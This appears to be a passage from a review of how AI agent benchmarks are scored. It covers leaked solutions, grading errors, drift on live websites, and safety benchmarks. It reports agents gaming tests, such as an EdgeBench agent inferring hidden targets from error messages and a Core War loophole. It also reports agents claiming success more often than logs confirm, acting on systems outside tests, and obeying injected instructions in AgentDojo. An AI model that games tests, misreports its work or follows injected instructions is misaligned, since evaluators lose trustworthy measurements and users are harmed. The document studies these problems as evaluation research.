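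The first and last rules therefore give rough lower and upper limits. Sol's honest result on these tasks presumably lies between them, but the recorded runs aren't enough to determine where. Harding and Sharadin's definition of capability doesn't resolve this, because it excludes success from gaming the test but doesn't treat a run in which the model wasn't really trying as proof of inability.

METR also had too few long tasks to estimate the curve precisely. The Decoder reports that only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. If a few of those are scored differently, the point where the curve crosses 50% can move a long way, and an estimate of 270 hours extends the curve far beyond most of the data. The shape of the curve is itself an assumption. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI systems rises fairly steadily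 with the time tasks take people, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises.

METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, but it based that conclusion on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

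In November, METR published new results. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present them in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warn that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Longer tasks should make the upper end of the curve less dependent on a handful of results, but they can't be used to determine whether an agent that cheated would have succeeded without cheating.

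### Running the task again without the leak

Repeating a run with the shortcut blocked can show whether the agent could have solved the problem without it. Anthropic did this with BrowseComp, a test in which agents search the web for facts that are hard to find. According to a correction to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document that reports the model's test results, an improved detection method had flagged 11 unintended solutions in a setup with several cooperating agents. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those 11 problems, and the agents still solved eight. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved five of its 11 flagged problems, according to its own system card.

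If we treat each set of 11 as a single case, G is about 0.27 for Opus and 0.55 for Sonnet. Counting all the flagged solutions as failures would therefore have been too harsh on both models, especially Opus. The overall scores fell only slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57% for Opus and from 82.62% to 82.07% for Sonnet. Each problem was rerun only once, so luck may have affected the results, and the detector may have missed leaks it didn't recognise. Still, these figures are better evidence of the models' search ability than any rule for rescoring the original runs.

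Anthropic marked all the problems flagged in its single-agent tests as wrong, three for Opus and nine for Sonnet, instead of rerunning them. This is quicker but has the same weakness as METR's usual rule.

### Correct work marked wrong

Shao and colleagues' definition of protocol validity requires that only agents with the ability being tested can pass, but it does not guarantee that those agents will pass. They found one AutoLab task in which inconsistent settings could force a score of zero whatever the agent did.

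Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, looked for scoring errors in 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. They judged 23 of the verdicts to be wrong (15.3%, 95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 of these runs, the agent had done the task correctly but the grader rejected its work, and in the other seven, the task was broken.

The graders in WebArena, a set of website tasks, marked an agent as failing although it had correctly listed five book recommendations. They rejected valid work in 5 of the 23 failures sampled. One OSWorld task was to report a laptop's battery percentage, but the virtual machine had no battery data. On AssistantBench, which uses the live web, agents encountered search engines that didn't work and tests designed to keep out automated visitors. No errors were detected in 24 runs scored by WorkArena's graders, which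 inspect records in business software. With such small samples, the differences between benchmarks are only suggestive.

The labels are also uncertain. Two language models reviewed all 150 runs, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. On those 104, the share of verdicts judged wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%, depending on the reviewer. Without the screenshots, the language models changed their judgments on 12 and 13 runs and found fewer cases of valid work marked wrong. An auditor who has only the agent's text and a final score could easily miss these errors.

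The 15.3% rate need not apply to better agents, because grading errors may make up a larger share of their recorded failures. If a grader rejects correct work on 4% of tasks, an agent that actually solves half the tasks would have only about 4% of its recorded failures caused by grading errors. For an agent that solves 96%, the share would be nearly half.

Dong and colleagues sampled no runs that were scored as passes, so their audit can't show whether these benchmarks overstate or understate success overall. Shao and colleagues mostly looked for runs wrongly scored as passes, and they used different benchmarks, so neither audit's error rate can be used to correct the other's.

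### What the repairs remove

Shao and colleagues recommend keeping graders and hidden data away from the agent, generating fresh secret inputs for each measured run, and preventing agents from reusing state between trials. *Every Model Cheats* reports that applying a published checklist to CVE-Bench, another cybersecurity test, reduced the overestimation of agents' performance by 33%. But each of these repairs also removes something from the environment, sometimes something a working agent would normally have.

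An agent loses little when its grader is isolated. The agent repairing the date function could still run the project's ordinary tests, while the tests that decide its score are kept elsewhere. Isolation also matters for safety, since Business Standard reports that some agents tested in 2026 acted on systems outside the test.

An EdgeBench agent worked out hidden targets from error messages over more than 400 submissions, which is a good reason to restrict what the grader reveals. But programmers routinely learn from failed tests, so limiting feedback also removes a normal part of their work. A designer could allow unlimited feedback on one set of cases and calculate the score from another.

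Blocking the web has a similar drawback. It would stop agents from copying the papers behind Frontier Science questions, but it would also stop them from reading papers as scientists do in their work. Dong and colleagues argue against a blanket ban when looking things up is part of the task. They suggest allowing only listed sites in closed environments and, on the live web, dating the tasks and recording which sources the agent used.

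Fresh inputs are the most useful fix when an agent is allowed to keep its work. Answers stored for last week's dates won't help with new dates, but a general date-parsing tool will still work. Fresh inputs would also stop many of the replay scripts that did well on fixed computer-use tasks from working. The drawback is that stored answers get no credit, even though they are useful when problems recur.

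Shao and colleagues recommend the more drastic step of clearing all state between trials, after examining a task based on Core War, a game in which small programs fight inside a simulated computer. The agent had to design a robust fighting program. Each opponent played 100 rounds in a row, and a small memory persisted between rounds. The agent wrote a program that tried two strategies in the early rounds, recorded which won more often, and used that one for the rest.

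Shao and colleagues classify this as exploiting a loophole, because the program was tuned to a predictable series of rounds against a single opponent. They would randomise the opponents and reset the memory. That suits a test of one fixed strategy, but adapting to an opponent is also a way to be robust. Varying the opponents while keeping the memory would show whether the program could adapt more generally, which can't be tested if the memory is reset.

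Evaluators can often avoid this by resetting the grader but not the agent's workspace. They would then need to verify more, because each task the agent completes changes the conditions for the next. If an agent alters a settings file during the second of ten tasks and the tests load that file, it could receive false passes on that task and the remaining eight. Clean copies of the tests would prevent this, and saving a copy of the workspace after each task would help auditors trace any other change that affected later scores. Shao and colleagues advise repeating an audit whenever the tasks, agents, harness or grader change.

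## Frozen tests compared with live websites and deployed agents

Resetting a container restores its files but has no effect on a website that someone else runs. Tasks on live sites can therefore change between tests even if neither the agents nor the evaluator changed anything. Stored tests avoid this drift, but they are much less realistic.

### How drift changes a score

Suppose an agent must find the cheapest single room in Lisbon for 14 March on a booking site. Once that date has passed, the task is impossible. If the site adds a button that sorts rooms by price, the task becomes almost trivial. If the cheapest hotel raises its prices, the task is as hard as before but has a different answer, and a grader that stores the old answer will fail an agent that finds the new one.

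Drift can make some tasks impossible and others trivial, and these effects can cancel out. Suppose an agent passes 60% of tasks and drift affects easy and hard tasks equally. If 12% of the tasks become impossible, its score falls to about 53%. But if 10% become impossible and 15% become trivial, its score stays at 0.75 × 60% + 15% = 60%, although a quarter of the tasks have changed.

Estimates of how quickly web tasks go out of date vary. *Mind2Web* (2023) collected tasks on real websites and tested agents on stored snapshots of the pages. About two years later, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, checked 650 randomly chosen Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. *WebForge* (2026) cites a lower figure from the WebCanvas project, in which 12% of sampled Mind2Web tasks expired within a year. At that rate, about 23% would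 expire in two years. The 47% figure may be higher partly because it includes tasks that can still be completed but whose recorded solutions no longer work.

An evaluator can partly correct for drift by retesting an old agent alongside a new one. Suppose the old agent scored 60% in January and 52% in July, and the new agent scores 57% in July. The new agent is five points better on the same July websites, even though its score is lower than the old agent's January score. The correction fails if the developer has withdrawn the old model, or if the websites changed in ways that suit one of the agents.

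A test can become outdated even when its websites are stored. A request to book a meeting for next Friday, for example, depends on the computer's clock as well as the stored pages. *WebPageBench* (2026), a web benchmark that evaluators can run on their own machines, automatically repairs time-dependent tasks.

A frozen test can also become easier without any change to its files. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) warns that this will happen to security benchmarks such as CyberGym, which contains 1,507 software vulnerabilities. As developers patch the flaws and publish the fixes, new models may learn the answers in training. The test also doesn't cover kinds of vulnerability that appeared after its release. The paper compares such benchmarks to intrusion-detection datasets from the early 1990s, which researchers used for over a decade although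 they were obsolete within two years.

### Stored sites and live sites

WebArena is a well-known frozen web test that runs on its own websites. According to *WebForge*, it has four self-contained web applications and 812 tasks, and programs check the results. People completed 78% of the tasks and GPT-4 about 14%. Online-Mind2Web instead has 300 tasks on 136 popular live websites. Xue and colleagues built it partly from the Mind2Web tasks that still worked.

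A stored snapshot can be even more restrictive than a self-hosted site. The original Mind2Web test doesn't let an agent explore beyond the recorded path, and neither do the phone benchmarks that pair each screenshot with one correct action. Mind2Web's designers expected systems trained on the snapshots to transfer readily to live sites, but left live testing for later work.

Live tests have their own selection problem. Xue and colleagues removed tasks on websites with strong protection against automated visitors, such as CAPTCHAs, the puzzles users solve to prove they are human. This was reasonable in a test of navigation, but an agent that customers can send to any website will run into those barriers. *TimeWarp* (2026), another web benchmark, predicts that sites will become more restrictive. It also notes that major changes to websites happen slowly, so studying their effects on live sites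 would take repeated tests over a long period.

Grading is usually harder on live sites too, because the evaluator can't inspect a company's database. Xue and colleagues built a language-model judge that looks at key screenshots from each run. It agreed with human judges about 85% of the time, and its overall success rates differed from theirs by an average of 3.8 percentage points. The second gap can be smaller because false passes and false failures offset each other. On 300 tasks, for instance, 28 false passes and 17 false failures would mean 45 wrong verdicts (15%) but raise the success rate by less than four points. Such a judge is more useful for comparing average scores than for deciding whether a particular run succeeded.

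Self-hosted tests can check the database directly, but *WebPageBench* notes that they typically check only the final state, which doesn't show how the agent reached it. WebPageBench therefore logs events during the run, and in its tests agents claimed success far more often than the log confirmed.

### A gap that isn't about freezing

The best-known gap in web-agent scores is between two live benchmarks, WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web. Developers had reported success rates of nearly 90% on WebVoyager, but when Xue and colleagues tested six agents on Online-Mind2Web, the best, OpenAI's Operator, completed 61% of the tasks. Only Operator and Claude Computer Use 3.7 did better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024.

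*Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) describes this result as showing that agents are up to 59% less competent on live websites than static benchmarks suggest. But WebVoyager also uses live websites, so the gap can't measure the effect of freezing websites.

The difference in tasks is a more likely explanation. WebVoyager covers only 15 websites, and a language model wrote many of its tasks. Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that searched Google, opened a result and looked for the answer there, doing nothing else on the site. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks, compared with 22% on Online-Mind2Web. In their main experiment, they told the agents not to use Google and gave them a website to start from. They also had people judge the results, whereas WebVoyager's automatic judge agreed poorly with human judgments. Any of these differences could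 have contributed to the gap.

Scores on the same live benchmark are also hard to compare over time. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) later ran Online-Mind2Web with 12 models in two harnesses. The best result was 42.3%, from GPT-5 in the SeeAct harness, well below Operator's earlier 61%. The websites may have become harder for agents, but the models and harnesses also differed, so the scores alone don't show why the result was lower.

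Repeating such tests can be expensive. One run of Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and scored 40.0% in the Browser-Use harness, while a run in SeeAct cost $246 and scored 36.7%. Monthly Browser-Use runs to track drift would cost almost $19,000 a year for one agent.

A cleaner comparison would keep the tasks the same and change only where the pages come from. BrowseComp, which tests agents on finding obscure facts, uses the live web, so its results depend on the search service and on which pages are available that day. BrowseComp-Plus instead gives agents a fixed collection of verified documents. Zhu and colleagues, who argue for matched conditions, suggest testing one agent on the live web, on a fixed snapshot and on snapshots from several dates. Comparing the agent's results across the dated snapshots would show the effect of drift, and comparing its results on the live web and a snapshot from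 the same day would show what it loses when it can reach only stored pages. They don't report results from such a test.

Evaluators can also add some of the live web's problems to a stored site. *WAREX* (2025) places a program between the agent and an existing benchmark to imitate network failures, attacks and changing content, and reports that agents did much worse. The evaluator knows which disturbance caused the drop because everything else stays the same. To predict an agent's success on real sites, the evaluator would also need to know how often each disturbance occurs there.

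### Would maintainers accept the repair?

In coding, researchers have compared a frozen benchmark's results with the judgments of people who maintain the software. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 stored problems from public software projects, and an agent passes if its patch, or set of edits, makes the chosen tests pass. Four programmers who maintain scikit-learn, Sphinx or pytest, three of the projects in the benchmark, reviewed 296 patches by agents for 95 of the problems. Nearly all the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch into the project's main code, without being told whether a person or an AI system had written it.

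Maintainers do not always agree on which patches are good enough. The four in this study accepted only 68% of the 47 human patches they reviewed, although the projects had merged all of them. The researchers therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. After this adjustment, the average acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points lower than the test score, and the maintainers would have rejected about half the patches that had passed the tests.

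The adjustment adds uncertainty. With 47 patches, the 95% interval around 68% runs from roughly 55% to 81%. If maintainers accepted 34% of an agent's patches, its adjusted rate could be from about 42% to 62%, even before allowing for error in the 34%. Dividing by 68% is also valid only if maintainers wrongly reject good patches from agents as often as good patches from people, and rarely accept bad ones. The overall finding doesn't depend on the adjustment, because the gap was larger without it, at about 35 points.

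Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other code or did not fix the reported problem. Maintainers care about style and conventions partly because they affect later work. A patch can repair the date function but make the code around it harder to understand, so the next repair takes longer. A benchmark that restores the old code before the next task can't measure that delay.

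This comparison doesn't show how agents perform in a live project. The maintainers reviewed the same patches to the same stored code that the tests checked, so the gap is due to the standard of judgement, not to the environment. The review was also artificial because the problems were old, the decisions had no consequences, and the maintainers couldn't use their projects' normal automated checks. They overlooked missing tests, which helped the agents. But the agents had only one attempt. Human contributors can usually revise a patch after receiving comments, and an agent that could do the same might have far more of its patches accepted.

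The comparison covers five models released between mid-2024 and autumn 2025. Over that period, test scores seemed to rise about 10 percentage points a year faster than acceptance rates. The evidence for this trend is weak. With only the models that were the best available at release, the difference falls to about four points a year and is not statistically significant.

### Instruction files for coding agents

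Programmers have begun to change their projects to make them easier for agents to work on. Many add an instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads when the agent starts. It may describe the project's layout, explain how to run the tests or state the maintainers' preferences. More than 60,000 public repositories had such a file by early 2026. Because the format was only standardised in August 2025, the code in most older benchmarks doesn't include one.

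Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether instruction files help coding agents. They ran four agents on 300 SWE-bench tasks from projects without such files, and on CtxBench, a set of 138 tasks they built from 12 newer and less popular projects whose developers had written one. Each agent tried every task once without a file and once with a file that its own model had generated. On CtxBench, each agent also tried every task with the developers' file.

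| Tasks | Who wrote the file | Change in success rate | p-value | Increase in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Model | −0.5% | 0.87 | 20% |
| CtxBench | Model | −2% | 0.37 | 23% |
| CtxBench | Developers | +2.4% | 0.21 | Up to 19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant. The developers' files did better than the generated ones (p = 0.038), but that difference would not remain significant after a standard correction for the four comparisons made.

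The instructions changed the agents' behavior. For example, agents used the package manager uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. But descriptions of a project's layout did not help them reach the relevant code sooner.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no measurable effect on correctness in a smaller experiment with newer models. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without instructions and 55.6% with the project's instruction file. OpenAI's Codex passed 58.8% without instructions and 56.9% with the file. Khatri examined runs that narrowly failed and concluded that the agents usually lacked programming skill, not information about the project.

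Khatri estimates that the true differences are under 10 percentage points for Claude Code and under 15 for Codex. These limits are uncertain because the experiment used only 15 to 17 tasks, and the agents always passed or always failed most of them, with or without the file. Khatri calculates that the experiment had only a 57% chance of detecting a 30-point difference.

In one project, the instruction file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and finished about a quarter faster. This result comes from only five tasks, and Khatri found it after the main analysis, but it suggests that an instruction file can save time even when it doesn't change the score.

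Both experiments suggest that the lack of an instruction file in older benchmarks has little effect on average test scores. The effect on cost is larger, so evaluators who compare agents by price should be more careful about using stored code from before 2025.

An older project still may not be equivalent to one that people have prepared for agents. Gloaguen and colleagues gave agents detailed task descriptions, which may have left less for the instruction files to add. They also graded only whether tests passed, while many instructions concern the style and conventions over which maintainers rejected patches. Finally, removing one file doesn't undo other changes developers may have made for agents, such as adding faster tests or simpler commands.

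The generated files are also a kind of persistent change, because one run of the agent writes a file that later runs use. On average, they raised costs without raising success. However, each agent wrote its file before attempting any tasks, so the file could describe the project but not record what the agent had learned from earlier mistakes. The result is therefore weak evidence about the value of notes an agent builds up as it works.

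### Websites that help or block agents

*Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark that rates how ready merchants are for agents, points out that an agent's failure on a live site may be due to its own limits, the site's restrictions or missing information, and that the result alone doesn't show which. For example, a shop might block automated visitors or leave the delivery time off the product page.

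Most web benchmarks keep the websites the same and compare agents. *Get In, Decide, Prove* keeps the task and data collection method the same and compares merchants. An evaluator could do both by sending several agents to several merchants with the same shopping list. If every agent fails with one merchant but succeeds with the others, that merchant is the more likely cause, although agents that use the same underlying model may share a weakness.

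Companies can also adapt their sites against an agent's interests. Research cited in *Get In, Decide, Prove* found that manipulative page designs, such as ones that push a visitor towards a particular choice, influence agents more readily than they influence people.

A frozen copy of a shop leaves out later changes of this kind. It will understate an agent's success if shops have since become easier for agents to use, and overstate it if more of them block or mislead automated visitors. For the agent being tested, these changes are drift, but agents as a group helped cause them, much as a bank's predictions can affect the people it makes predictions about.

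### Do realistic tests find more unsafe behaviour?

Safety researchers worry about realism for a different reason. An agent that behaves well in a simplified test might cause harm in use. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, May 2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks that test how safely agents behave, and concluded that those with more realistic environments consistently report more unsafe behaviour than less realistic ones that test similar risks.

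The main example compares OpenAgentSafety with ToolEmu. OpenAgentSafety gives agents real tools, including a browser and a command line, inside containers. It reports unsafe behaviour in 50% to 86% of tasks that gave agents an opportunity for it, even when the user had no harmful intent. In ToolEmu, a language model simulates the tools' responses, and the failure rate was 23.9%.

These figures don't isolate the effect of realism. The benchmarks use different tasks and appeared about two years apart. The first figure is a range across several agents and covers only tasks that gave them a chance to do harm, while 23.9% is the rate for the safest agent in ToolEmu. Human reviewers also judged that 31% of the failures ToolEmu identified were not realistic risks.

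In a separate experiment, Li, Fung and colleagues tested 12 models on four of the benchmarks, and the results show how much the choice of task can matter. They classify two of the benchmarks as sandboxed, meaning the agent uses real or structured tools in an isolated setting. They consider the other two, which run real tools in containers, more realistic. The table shows results for three of the models, with higher percentages meaning more unsafe behaviour.

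| Benchmark and risk | Environment | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, carrying out harmful requests | Sandboxed | 6% | 4% | 74% |
| InjecAgent, obeying instructions hidden in data | Sandboxed | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| AgentDojo, obeying instructions hidden in data | Containers | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| ODCV-Bench, breaking rules to reach a target | Containers | 12% | 24% | 67% |

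Claude Opus 4.6 had an unsafe rate of 100% on one container benchmark and 12% on the other. Grok's rates on the two sandboxed benchmarks were 74% and 2%. Differences this large between benchmarks at the same level of realism show that other features of the tests can easily matter more than realism. The four benchmarks also ranked the models in unrelated orders.

Comparing InjecAgent with AgentDojo gives the realism claim more support. Both test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads, and all 12 models did worse on AgentDojo, which has the more realistic environment. But the two benchmarks use different attacks, tools and tasks, so AgentDojo's attacks may just be more effective.

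More realism could also lower the unsafe rate. If a realistic website is harder to use, an agent may cause less harm there because it gets less done. In WASP, a test of attacks on web agents that the review classifies as live, attackers partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but agents often weren't competent enough to finish what the attackers wanted. Li, Fung and colleagues are more concerned about the less realistic tests that dominate the field, which they think may make agents look too safe as the agents become more capable.

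To isolate the effect of realism, researchers would have to give the same agents the same tasks and attacks in both kinds of environment and apply one definition of unsafe behaviour. They would also need to measure how often the agents complete ordinary tasks, to distinguish caution from inability.

Such an experiment would still not show how often deployed agents cause harm. Li, Fung and colleagues note that nobody has checked the benchmarks' results against records of real incidents, or systematically measured how safety changes as an agent is used for longer. They recommend testing each agent over at least ten sessions, with attention to outdated instructions and to safety rules lost when the harness summarises a long history. A benchmark that always starts with an empty history would miss both problems.

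### Testing on live systems

Abdelnabi and colleagues discuss live evaluation of security agents, in which an agent looks for flaws in systems people currently use. Companies already pay human researchers to do this through bug bounty programmes. An agent in such a test would encounter the latest patches, real settings and newly discovered kinds of flaw. It also couldn't have memorised solutions to problems that nobody had found before.

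Testing agents on live systems is risky because an agent that damages one harms the system's owner and customers. Evaluators could restrict the agent to reading, but then they would learn little about what happens when it makes changes. Live tests are also less repeatable, because once an agent has reported a flaw and the owner has fixed it, the next agent can't attempt the same task.

A live test can also make it hard to tell what an agent has achieved. Abdelnabi and colleagues warn that a security agent may write code containing vulnerabilities that it could then discover and report, or may accidentally repair a flaw before finding it. An evaluator can compare a frozen copy of the system before and after the run, but other people may change a live system in the meantime.

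A test on a live system doesn't necessarily measure how an agent's earlier work affects its later tasks. Online-Mind2Web, for example, gives each task its own starting page. An agent that only searches and reads leaves almost nothing behind that could affect its next task. Removing the reset between tasks makes a difference only if the agent can make changes and then has to work with them.

### A stable set and a refreshed set

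Abdelnabi and colleagues think a hybrid may be more practical. An evaluator would keep one set of tasks unchanged to compare agents over the years and regularly replace a second set with tasks based on recent vulnerabilities and competitions. They compare the refreshed set to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes with what people buy.

Comparing the two sets can help reveal memorisation. If new models improve on the stable tasks but not on the refreshed ones, they may have learned the old answers. The new tasks may also be harder, so the evaluator needs to test a model whose training ended before either set became public. If that model scores 50% on the old tasks and 40% on the new ones, the new tasks are about ten points harder for it, because it can't have memorised either set. If a newer model scores 80% on the old tasks and 55% on the new ones, difficulty probably explains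 only part of its 25-point drop.

This method requires many new tasks. With 100 tasks in each set and scores near 50%, the difference between the sets has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so a ten-point gap could be due to chance. Using 400 tasks in each set would halve this error, but someone would have to write and check hundreds of tasks at every update. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) warns that results from live web tests become less reliable unless someone maintains the tasks regularly.

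Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that agents could generate new tasks, which would reduce the work. But the agents writing the tasks may have the same blind spots as the agents attempting them. Using models from several developers would reduce this risk, although models trained on similar data could still overlook the same things.

Refreshing the tasks doesn't by itself measure persistent change, because each new task may still begin in a clean container. An evaluator could also refresh series of linked tasks, keeping one series for comparison over time and regularly adding new ones.

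### Living laboratories

*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "living lab" for agents that act on someone's behalf. The lab would test a service episode rather than a single task. An episode includes who gave the agent authority, what the agent promised to others, and the state of the world before and after. For example, an agent might book the right flight without the required approval. An ordinary benchmark could count this as a success, but the living lab would record the flight and the missing approval separately. It would also record how much work people did to supervise the agent.

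Real people would help set the goals, review important decisions and learn from failures, but they wouldn't have to take part in every run. The lab could replace a real traveller with a replay of the traveller's earlier decisions, a set of fixed rules or another AI agent. The lab's surroundings could range from software simulations to physical equipment. Researchers would have to report which parts were real and how any substitutions changed the test.

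To reduce the danger of realistic tests, the lab would check each important action before the agent carried it out. If the agent lacked authority, the lab would block the action. If its authority was unclear, the lab would ask a person or hold the action until more information arrived, and would never treat an unanswered question as permission. These checks would protect people during the test, but researchers wouldn't see the consequences of the blocked actions.

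Simulated people make runs easier to repeat but can bias the results. Wang and colleagues point out that a simulated customer who always cooperates will make an agent look more reliable than it is. They ask researchers to check the simulated person against real behaviour or show how the results change with a different one. Real participants avoid this problem, but they cost more, behave differently between runs and remember earlier ones.

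It is harder to tell why an agent succeeds or fails when more of its surroundings vary. If an agent does well in software but badly with real staff and machinery, the cause may be slow approvals, the equipment or the agent's own planning. Wang and colleagues propose keeping versioned records of the participants, rules and environment so that researchers can change one part at a time.

So far, the living lab is a proposal with a small working example of some of its software rules. Wang and colleagues describe invented travel and factory cases and do not claim to have tested whether the method predicts how agents behave in real services. Researchers could first test this with a service that already uses an agent. They would run the agent in the lab, predict how many bookings would lack approval or need human correction over the next month, and compare the predictions with the company's records.
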